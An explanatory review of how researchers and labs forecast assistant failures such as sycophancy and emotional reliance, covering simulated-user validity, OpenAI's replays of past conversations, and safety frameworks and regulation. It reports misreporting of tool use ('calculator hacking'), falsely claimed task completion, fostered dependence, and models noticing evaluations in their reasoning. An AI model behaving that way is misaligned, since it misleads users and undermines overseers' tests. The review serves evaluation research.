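Researchers often report validating a simulated user, but they may mean very different things by it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used simulated users with various levels of distress, some of whom had delusions. Two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology read individual messages and rated the distress and delusional content. Comparing their ratings with the intended labels showed whether the simulator had followed its instructions, but not whether a real person in that state would write such a message.

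In one of two other checks, Ibrahim and colleagues had crowdworkers read 290 of the conversations and rate how human-like each side seemed. The simulated user averaged 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the assistants. But a simulated user may seem human and still behave in ways that few real users do.

In the larger check, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people each talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show humanlike behaviours often and the other rarely. People rated the first 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours counted in the automated test affect how humanlike an assistant seems to people. It doesn't establish that the simulated users behaved like the real ones, because the researchers didn't compare the two groups' messages.

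To check whether simulated users behave enough like real ones, researchers need to put both in the same situation and compare what they do. Several groups did this in 2026.

### Politer, wordier and slower to leave

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. About 29 per cent of the people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of the GPT-4o simulator's. The people were polite in 15 per cent of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49 per cent. When something went wrong, the people were more likely to accuse the assistant, while simulators often calmly suggested another approach.

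These differences made the assistant look better than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues tried to fix one simulator with a prompt based on their findings. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

Simulated users also reveal more about themselves than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations, 62 of them about mental health, with simulated conversations about the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Prompted simulators wrote 309 to 2,102, mentioned relationships and plans more often, and gave much more positive feedback. A model trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour on most measures, though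 it wrote only 90 words.

This may make a test of emotional reliance too easy. A simulated student might say they are lonely, have stopped seeing friends and now talk only to the assistant, which gives the assistant plenty of reasons to encourage human contact. A real student might write only that they are staying in again. Mpathic's results suggest models are much more likely to miss the second kind of message.

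*Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes simulated therapy clients as unusually open and receptive, whereas nearly all real clients resist their counsellor to some extent. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts found a simulated client too agreeable, too shallow and too grammatical.

Patience is harder to study because participants who are paid to complete a task have little reason to quit. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a simulator generated the customer's next message from the conversation so far.

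The simulator closely matched the customers who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, real customers resisted the agent in 25.1 per cent of messages and simulated ones in 13.5 per cent. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely as real ones to appear to be considering a purchase. When Chen added an instruction allowing simulated customers to lose interest, the simulator's average error fell to a fifth, but it then made too many of the eventual buyers lose interest.

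A lab that tested a pushy assistant on simulated users who never leave would overestimate how well pressure works. Their effect on a forecast of emotional reliance is less clear. They give the assistant more opportunities to encourage dependence than most real users would, but the people at greatest risk may not leave either.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had been through delusional spirals. The median conversation had 14 messages, similar in length to many simulated tests. But each person averaged about 250 conversations and 20,000 messages, so a test of one short conversation leaves out nearly all of the history in which the beliefs developed.

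### Do simulated users push back for the same reasons?

A sycophancy test depends on what users do when an assistant disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) studied this using 1,777 assistant replies from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In each reply, the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang compared the user's next message with one from a simulator.

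Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, a small GPT-6 model, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each. Its overall rate was nearly twice that of real users, but a lab that measured only the overall rate would have missed that the simulator pushed back no more often after challenges than after endorsements.

The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21 per cent of the time if a grader judged the assistant correct and 49 per cent if the grader judged it wrong. For real users, the figures were 19 and 24 per cent. The simulator also disputed many replies in which the assistant endorsed a false claim made by the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user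 then repeated the argument, but the simulator explained what was wrong with it.

If a simulated user objects mainly when the assistant is wrong, the assistant is often right to give in, so the test reveals little about whether it will stick to a correct answer when a mistaken user insists. Huang used language models to label pushback and correctness. With one of two alternative graders, the simulator and real users were almost equally sensitive to disagreement. The effect of correctness held up better when another model relabelled some of the conversations.

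Other simulators did better. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4 per cent of challenges and 23.6 per cent of endorsements. It reacted to disagreement about as strongly as real users did, but objected far too often overall. A lab can also script the simulated user to insist whether or not the assistant is right, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. The test then measures how well the assistant resists a chosen amount of pressure. The lab still has to estimate how many users will apply that much.

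### Ranking models is easier than predicting people

An unrealistic simulated user may still identify the better of two models. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and say which they preferred, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual choices poorly. They also chose different topics from the real participants and were much more alike than the real participants were.

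That lack of variety is a serious problem for forecasting rare failures, because they may depend on a few unusual users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 24 simulators differed from real users in coding and writing conversations. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users doing similar coding tasks differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Larger models weren't reliably more realistic, but combining two simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using either alone.

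The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators were least accurate at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English. In the *FIGS* tests, changing the simulator barely affected the sycophancy rates but did affect the empathy scores, so a lab has to check each measure separately.

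A lab can reasonably use simulated users to check whether a failure is possible and to look for large differences between models, especially if several simulators agree. It has much less reason to use the simulated failure rate to predict how common the failure will be among real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller, varied set of the tests with people to see whether the conclusions hold. For emotional reliance, the lab would also need to know how closely the simulator resembles the few users who become heavily attached, which the comparisons with shoppers and programmers can't show.

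### When dependence is a number in a program

Even a perfectly realistic simulated user can't become lonely or dependent. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and sometimes take their troubles to an AI counsellor. Each student has five scores between 0 and 1, including stress, self-reliance and "AI dependence". After each consultation, a second language model adjusts the scores based on the exchange.

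The researchers compared six styles of AI counsellor with a classroom that had no AI. In all ten simulated classrooms, a counsellor that affirmed whatever students said left them with more "dependence" and less self-reliance than students without AI. The program's rules produced much of this difference.

Without AI, a student's dependence score can never rise and their self-reliance can never fall, because only the model that scores the consultations can change them in those directions. A stressed student consults the AI 10 per cent of the time with a dependence score of 0.1 and 40 per cent of the time with a score of 0.4. The higher score also makes the student less likely to chat with classmates and triggers a prewritten message about depending on the AI. The simulation therefore assumes that dependence leads to more AI use and less human contact, which a study with people would have to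 test.

The rules did not determine every result, since a counsellor that offered practical solutions made no consistent difference compared with having no AI. But some results depended on the size of the score changes. The affirming counsellor slightly reduced stress in the original version but increased it when the researchers made each change smaller. They state that none of the scores measure effects on people. A lab could use the simulation to choose which styles to compare in a trial, such as affirmation and practical advice, but the lab would have to ask real students whether they had become more dependent.

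## Can replaying old conversations forecast a new model's failures?

A lab with a popular assistant already has millions of real user messages, so it doesn't have to invent them. Deployment simulation replays these old conversations with a new model. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of whether replays could forecast how often a new model would fail after release, which neither hard prompts nor simulated users can reliably do.

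### The five steps

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and OpenAI wants a forecast for GPT-5.4.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest. The part it keeps is the prefix.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a reply to the last message in each prefix, in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
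3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. OpenAI fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of failure, and the grader labels the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

For example, a student might have exchanged 30 messages with GPT-5.2 about a lonely week. If OpenAI picks the student's twelfth message, GPT-5.4 is given the conversation through that message and writes its own reply, which the student never receives. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replies generated this way from all kinds of conversations, the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies.

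The replay stops after one reply because the student never responded to GPT-5.4.

### The study

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They studied only the slower "Thinking" versions. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may prefer temporary chats for very private matters, so the sample may contain too few of the most intimate conversations.

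The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were types of forbidden content, including harassment, encouragement of emotional reliance, and replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. General sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update, was not on the list, but a lab could add it by writing another grader.

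To measure accuracy, the researchers used an error factor, which is the larger of the two ratios between the forecast rate *f* and the observed rate *o*:

error factor = max(*f*/*o*, *o*/*f*)

A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error factor of 2 whether the true rate is 20 or 5. A perfect forecast has an error factor of 1. Being off by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common failures, whereas a simple difference would make errors on rare failures look trivial.

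OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are a hundred times as common as others, so someone who knew only that models often invent facts and rarely praise extremists would also achieve a high correlation.

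### Direction and rate

Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's existing hard prompts across nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92 per cent), and hard prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism, so that test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, replays were right nine times out of ten and hard prompts seven times out of ten, a much smaller advantage for replays. The nine categories did not include emotional reliance or delusions. Across all 20 categories, replays predicted the direction of large changes 84 per cent of the time.

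Forecasting the rate itself was harder. The researchers compared replays with a simple rule that assumes each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, replays beat this rule in 11 of 20 categories but were no better overall. On the study's main statistical test, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replays about two-thirds of the time.

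Replays beat a rule that assumes no change in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The researchers consider the large changes more important for release decisions. However, that rule is bound to do badly where the change is large, and a lab can't know before launch which categories will change that much.

The main test also provides little information about social failures. It scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the observed number of failures, so common failures counted most. Fabricated facts contributed 29 times as much as emotional reliance to the difference in score between replays and the no-change rule. A lab that cares mainly about emotional reliance should therefore look at that category separately.

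### Changes to the forecasts

The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in early March 2026. After the model's release, they made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real failure rates.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. They had made an error converting hard-prompt scores into rates, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made both rival methods look better. The *p*-value for replays beating hard prompts on rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers say this result should no longer count as confirmation. Because the corrections hurt their own method, there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the analysis in its favour.

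### Can a model recognise a replay?

To compare replays with traditional tests, Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests or real use. For each kind of traditional test, it classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts as tests. It classified only 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of replays. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

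A model that can recognise a test may not consider whether it is in one unless asked. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on every measure of awareness.

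This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 treated replays much like real use, but weaker evidence against the usual social tests. The traditional tests in the comparison covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, often in an obvious format such as an exam question. None involved a simulated user looking for company. OpenAI's hard prompts also begin with real conversations, so they may share much of the replays' advantage.

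Newer models may be better at recognising that a replay is a test, so a lab can't assume that a replay one model mistook for real use will also convince the next. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. Coding replays are harder to disguise than chats, though, because another model has to imitate the files and programs that the agent uses.

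### The forecast for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included a first set of replay forecasts when the model came out in March, expressed as the share of replies without a failure. For emotional reliance, the share was 99.9838 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 99.9904 per cent for GPT-5.4. One commentary, *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade*, dismissed the table with "okay, four nines, we get it".

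The numbers correspond to 16.2 bad replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 9.6 for GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was forecasting a fall of about 40 per cent. It expected the real rates to be lower than the replays indicated, because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model itself. OpenAI concluded in the card that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in forbidden or misaligned behaviour.

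Williams and colleagues later compared their revised April forecasts with what happened. The table shows the three categories closest to users' mental health and attachment. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor of forecast | Error factor if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
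| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In all three categories, OpenAI would have come closer by assuming that nothing would change. Emotional reliance was the worst case.

Chance probably doesn't explain that miss. If OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, the forecast of 10.6 per 100,000 rests on about 21 failures. With so few failures, chance could have moved the forecast anywhere between about 7 and 16, but is unlikely to have moved it as far as the observed 32. The observed rate is more certain because it rests on about 225 failures in 700,000 conversations. The forecast for delusions rests on only about six failures, so chance could easily explain that smaller miss.

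OpenAI's tests with simulated users were also misleading. GPT-5.4's system card, published at launch, showed improved test scores on emotional reliance, delusions and self-harm. On emotional reliance, bad messages in the test had fallen from 47 per 1,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15. In real use, however, the rates rose for emotional reliance and delusions, and improved only for self-harm.

Neither OpenAI's paper nor its system cards compare these scores with the production rates. The comparison is loose because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and hold long conversations, whereas production traffic includes everyone. GPT-5.4 may have become better at refusing a user who demands an exclusive relationship, while more often adding a possessive or clinging remark to an ordinary chat. If so, both measurements are right, but the tests with simulated users still predicted poorly what most people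 would encounter.

Before launch, OpenAI had two different tests of emotional reliance, and both pointed to an improvement. Their agreement is reassuring only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, and neither involved real people responding to GPT-5.4.

### Why the forecast was too low

Old conversations are shaped by the old model's habits. Suppose GPT-5.4 is slightly warmer than GPT-5.2. A student might confide a little more after each reply, and by the twelfth message the conversation would be more intimate than it ever became with GPT-5.2. A replay instead has GPT-5.4 continue the less intimate conversation the student had with GPT-5.2, where it has less opportunity to encourage dependence.

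The mix of users can change as well. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. OpenAI had scheduled the retirement of GPT-4o, the model whose earlier withdrawal caused such distress, for a date between those periods. If some of its most attached users moved to GPT-5.4 Thinking, they would have brought conversations that were rare in the older sample. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking whether former GPT-4o users received a large share of the bad replies.

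Williams and colleagues measured how much these changes in conversations mattered. After the release, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Comparing this replay with the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations, since only the prefixes differ. Comparing it with the real rate shows the effect of the replay environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. The two effects multiply:

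observed / forecast = (observed / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / forecast)

Across all 20 categories, the largest error from using old conversations was a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of 3.0, so using old conversations can't explain the whole error. The environment must account for a factor of at least about 1.2 (3.0/2.5), and possibly much more.

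The replay environment caused most of the study's largest errors. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it. For social failures, a lab would also have to include in the replay whatever the product remembers about each user, because a user profile can make a model more agreeable.

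Replaying only one reply is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is limited. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, which did not meaningfully improve their estimates. They give no separate result for emotional reliance, where a gradual change over many messages seems most likely to matter. If a simulated user writes the user's side of the extra turns, it will again be too polite, too open and endlessly patient.

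This limit is more serious for rapport jailbreaks. A user who got GPT-5.2 to comply after 20 messages chose each one in response to its refusals. GPT-5.4 may resist the same messages, but the replay can't show what the user would have tried next. A low forecast may therefore mean only that old tactics no longer work.

Grader errors probably don't explain the miss. The same grader labelled the replays and the real replies, so its errors could have created the gap only if it treated the two differently. If it missed half of all failures, both rates would halve and the error factor would stay the same. False alarms would make the forecast look better than it was. If the grader wrongly flagged 5 harmless replies in every 100,000, the true rates would be about 5.6 and 27.1 per 100,000, and the error factor would be 4.8 instead of 3.0.

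Timing may also have contributed to the error. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of that variation. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations would probably have reduced the error.

A lab can also follow a replay with a small live test. Unlike a replay, this lets people respond to the new model. Some users will receive bad replies, but far fewer than in a full release. As calculated earlier, about 180,000 graded replies from each model would usually be enough to tell a rate of 12.6 from one of 32.1, even with several replies from each user.

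### Finding a new kind of failure

The audit in the third step has a better record, although that record consists of a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before launch. The old conversations didn't need to contain calculator hacking, because the new model produced it in response to ordinary questions.

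For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and they found none. This assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. It did detect calculator hacking, but that failure was fairly common and easy to recognize, because the model was using a search tool to do arithmetic. A new form of emotional manipulation might be spread over several kind-sounding replies, and an audit that covers one new reply per conversation could miss it.

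### Replays in later system cards

OpenAI used replays again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of "significant biases", because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations did not reproduce that model's real failure rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution. OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than comparing the new model's replay with the old model's real failure rate. If the replay environment hides half of each model's failures, the predicted change is still correct. But the method can't correct for the influence of the old conversations, because GPT-5.5 shaped the conversations that both models continue.

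The comparison predicted that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40 per cent, from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of replies, and that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40 per cent. No other change in forbidden content was statistically significant. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold, which gives a false alarm up to one time in ten, and did not adjust it for the number of categories. One of the two changes could therefore well be due to chance.

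A rate of 0.03 per cent is 30 per 100,000, about six times the rate of reinforced delusions that Williams and colleagues had observed for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 may not have been six times worse, since OpenAI had changed its replay software and says that its graders and policies also change over time. For the same reason, OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, and it promised to make such checks a priority in future. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complained that because methods change, many measurements can't be compared with those in earlier system cards. A lab can avoid this by running the old graders alongside the new ones for one release.

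Williams and colleagues studied only Thinking models, so OpenAI's published forecasts also leave out much of what people use. In August 2026, OpenAI tested the safety of its updated GPT-5.6 models at their lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. People who want company have little reason to choose a model that takes longer to answer, so the replays may have missed many of the conversations in which users become dependent.

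In September, OpenAI used replays to forecast how GPT-6 Astra would misbehave in coding work by OpenAI employees. Astra received 34 serious flags, fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But those tasks give a model few chances to encourage dependence. The system card's results on emotional reliance came instead from difficult examples and tests with simulated users, and the simulated-user tests had predicted a change in the wrong direction for GPT-5.4.

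### Replaying public conversations

Researchers without access to a lab's private conversations can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when people received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

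Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones but far too rough to detect a change like the one in GPT-5.4's emotional reliance. Forecasts were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which hardly appear in WildChat.

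WildChat is also a doubtful source of evidence about emotional reliance. About two-thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll replayed had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. Users knew that researchers would publish their conversations, so they had good reason to leave out intimate matters.

Public conversations allow comparisons between companies that can't share private data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four labs and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure general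 quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

The ranking can't show which company's model is least likely to encourage dependence, because 10,000 replies would contain only about three such failures even at GPT-5.4's rate of 32 per 100,000.

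## Who has to make these forecasts, and can outsiders check them?

OpenAI chose to publish its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the errors in them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to make some of them law.

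### What the labs have promised

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative said the company had developed new tests for it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches the harmful manipulation threshold in the April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely.

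Google assesses each new frontier model against this threshold before its first general release. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have become materially more capable. It also sets an alert level slightly below the threshold, to warn that a model may cross it before the next assessment. This alert is a forecast of growing ability, but not of how often the model will manipulate ordinary users. A routine update that made an assistant more flattering, like OpenAI's in April 2025, might not require a new assessment.

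Google calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and treats the danger as misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate others. If a model crossed the threshold, Google could still release it after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. In judging what is acceptable, Google may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Holding back one model does little good if people can easily use another, but if every lab reasons this way, they will all end up matching the safeguards of the least careful one.

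OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the earlier version, it had promised not to release a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. OpenAI said the framework now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion did not meet that definition. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

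OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update less than two weeks after it removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The persuasion category probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because OpenAI had used it to test whether a model could change political opinions. But by removing it, OpenAI gave up a limit that it had set in advance. OpenAI now regularly measures emotional reliance, but it released GPT-5.1 despite lower scores and didn't state what score would have been too low.

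Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concentrates on weapons and on AI that automates research or undermines human control. The version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 sets no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy and publishes results, but the policy doesn't tie any release decision to them.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

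The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. A signatory must test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. It must then monitor the model and report serious incidents. In many cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. But the estimate can be a verbal rating such as "low", and the public may see only a summary.

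The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. An assistant that gradually makes lonely people dependent on it doesn't clearly fit this definition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so they might have to consider this kind of dependence there.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general assistants. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many people in crisis received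 no referral.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Operators must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Neither state's companion law requires a company to predict how a new model will affect users.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm before and after release. The order does not require them to run any new tests.

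| Rule or inquiry | Forecast | Test before release | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's framework | Only a warning that a capability threshold is near | Yes | To governments, in some serious cases |
| OpenAI's framework | None for persuasion | None for persuasion | None for persuasion |
| Anthropic's policy | None for manipulation | None for manipulation | None for manipulation |
| EU code of practice | An estimate of likelihood and severity, which may be verbal | Yes | Monitoring and serious incidents |
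| California's SB 243 | No | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | No | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | No | No | Answers about existing practice |

### What an outsider would need

In a 2024 essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Alan Chan proposed testing the people who make predictions as well as the models. In his "prediction evaluation", a team sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on another before anyone runs the second set. For example, the team might see how a model handles 200 conversations about loneliness, then predict how it will handle 200 about bereavement. If the team's predictions are often wrong, a lab should be less confident that its tests show how the model will behave elsewhere.

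Chan's method can be used before release, but the team is still predicting the results of other tests. To check a forecast about real use, an outsider needs three things:

- **A stated rate.** "No significant increase" is too vague. "Between 7 and 16 failures per 100,000 replies in the first month" can turn out to be wrong.
- **A fixed measure.** The lab has to use the same grader, with the same instructions, on the same kinds of conversations before and after release.
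- **The result after release.** The lab has to publish it even when the forecast was wrong.

OpenAI provided all three for GPT-5.4, although outsiders could not rerun the study on the private conversations. OpenAI's system cards have usually provided less. In August 2026, it reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in conversations with simulated users about self-harm. Failures rose from 33 to 99 per 1,000 messages. It also said a live test had found no increase in bad replies, but it gave neither the rates nor the size of the test, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect an increase.

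A month later, OpenAI published forecasts for coding work in the GPT-6 Astra card, but none for emotional reliance. OpenAI also changes its measures between cards, so readers generally can't compare the scores.

### Two verdicts on ChatGPT for teenagers

Outsiders can also run their own tests. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a new version of the product, with more protections and parental controls. ChatGPT turns on the product's features and safeguards for users who are, or seem to be, aged 13 to 17. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its test categories for users under 18. In October, Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

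The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests by the group's research arm. Testers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

| | OpenAI | Youth AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Product tested | GPT-6 Astra, with protections for under-18s | ChatGPT as teenagers would use it; underlying model not named |
| Dates | Published 3 September | 13 July to 17 August, and 25 August to 28 September |
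| Conversations | Difficult examples derived from real use | Prompts written for the tests |
| What counted as success | Following OpenAI's rules for teenagers | In a crisis, pointing to a hotline, a professional or other medical help |
| Main result | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories | Help named for 74 per cent of the prompts that called for it |

Both results could be correct. A reply that refuses to help a teenager hide an eating disorder but doesn't mention a doctor might pass OpenAI's test, yet it would fail the Institute's. The Institute also found that ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Its main complaint was that ChatGPT too often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to support.

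The findings on emotional reliance are harder to reconcile. OpenAI reported an improvement, while the Institute found that most replies to its 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects had barely changed. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it gave the same reply before and after the launch: "You don't have to stop talking to me." But the Institute published examples rather than a failure rate, so its evidence can't rule out a modest average improvement.

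The two organisations may also have tested different models. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's models on 6 August, during the Institute's first round of tests, and released Astra on 3 September, during the second. The Institute acknowledges that a change of model could explain differences between its rounds. It published its rating on 7 October, the same day OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for another update, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. If an outside test takes two months, the product will probably have changed by the time the results are published.

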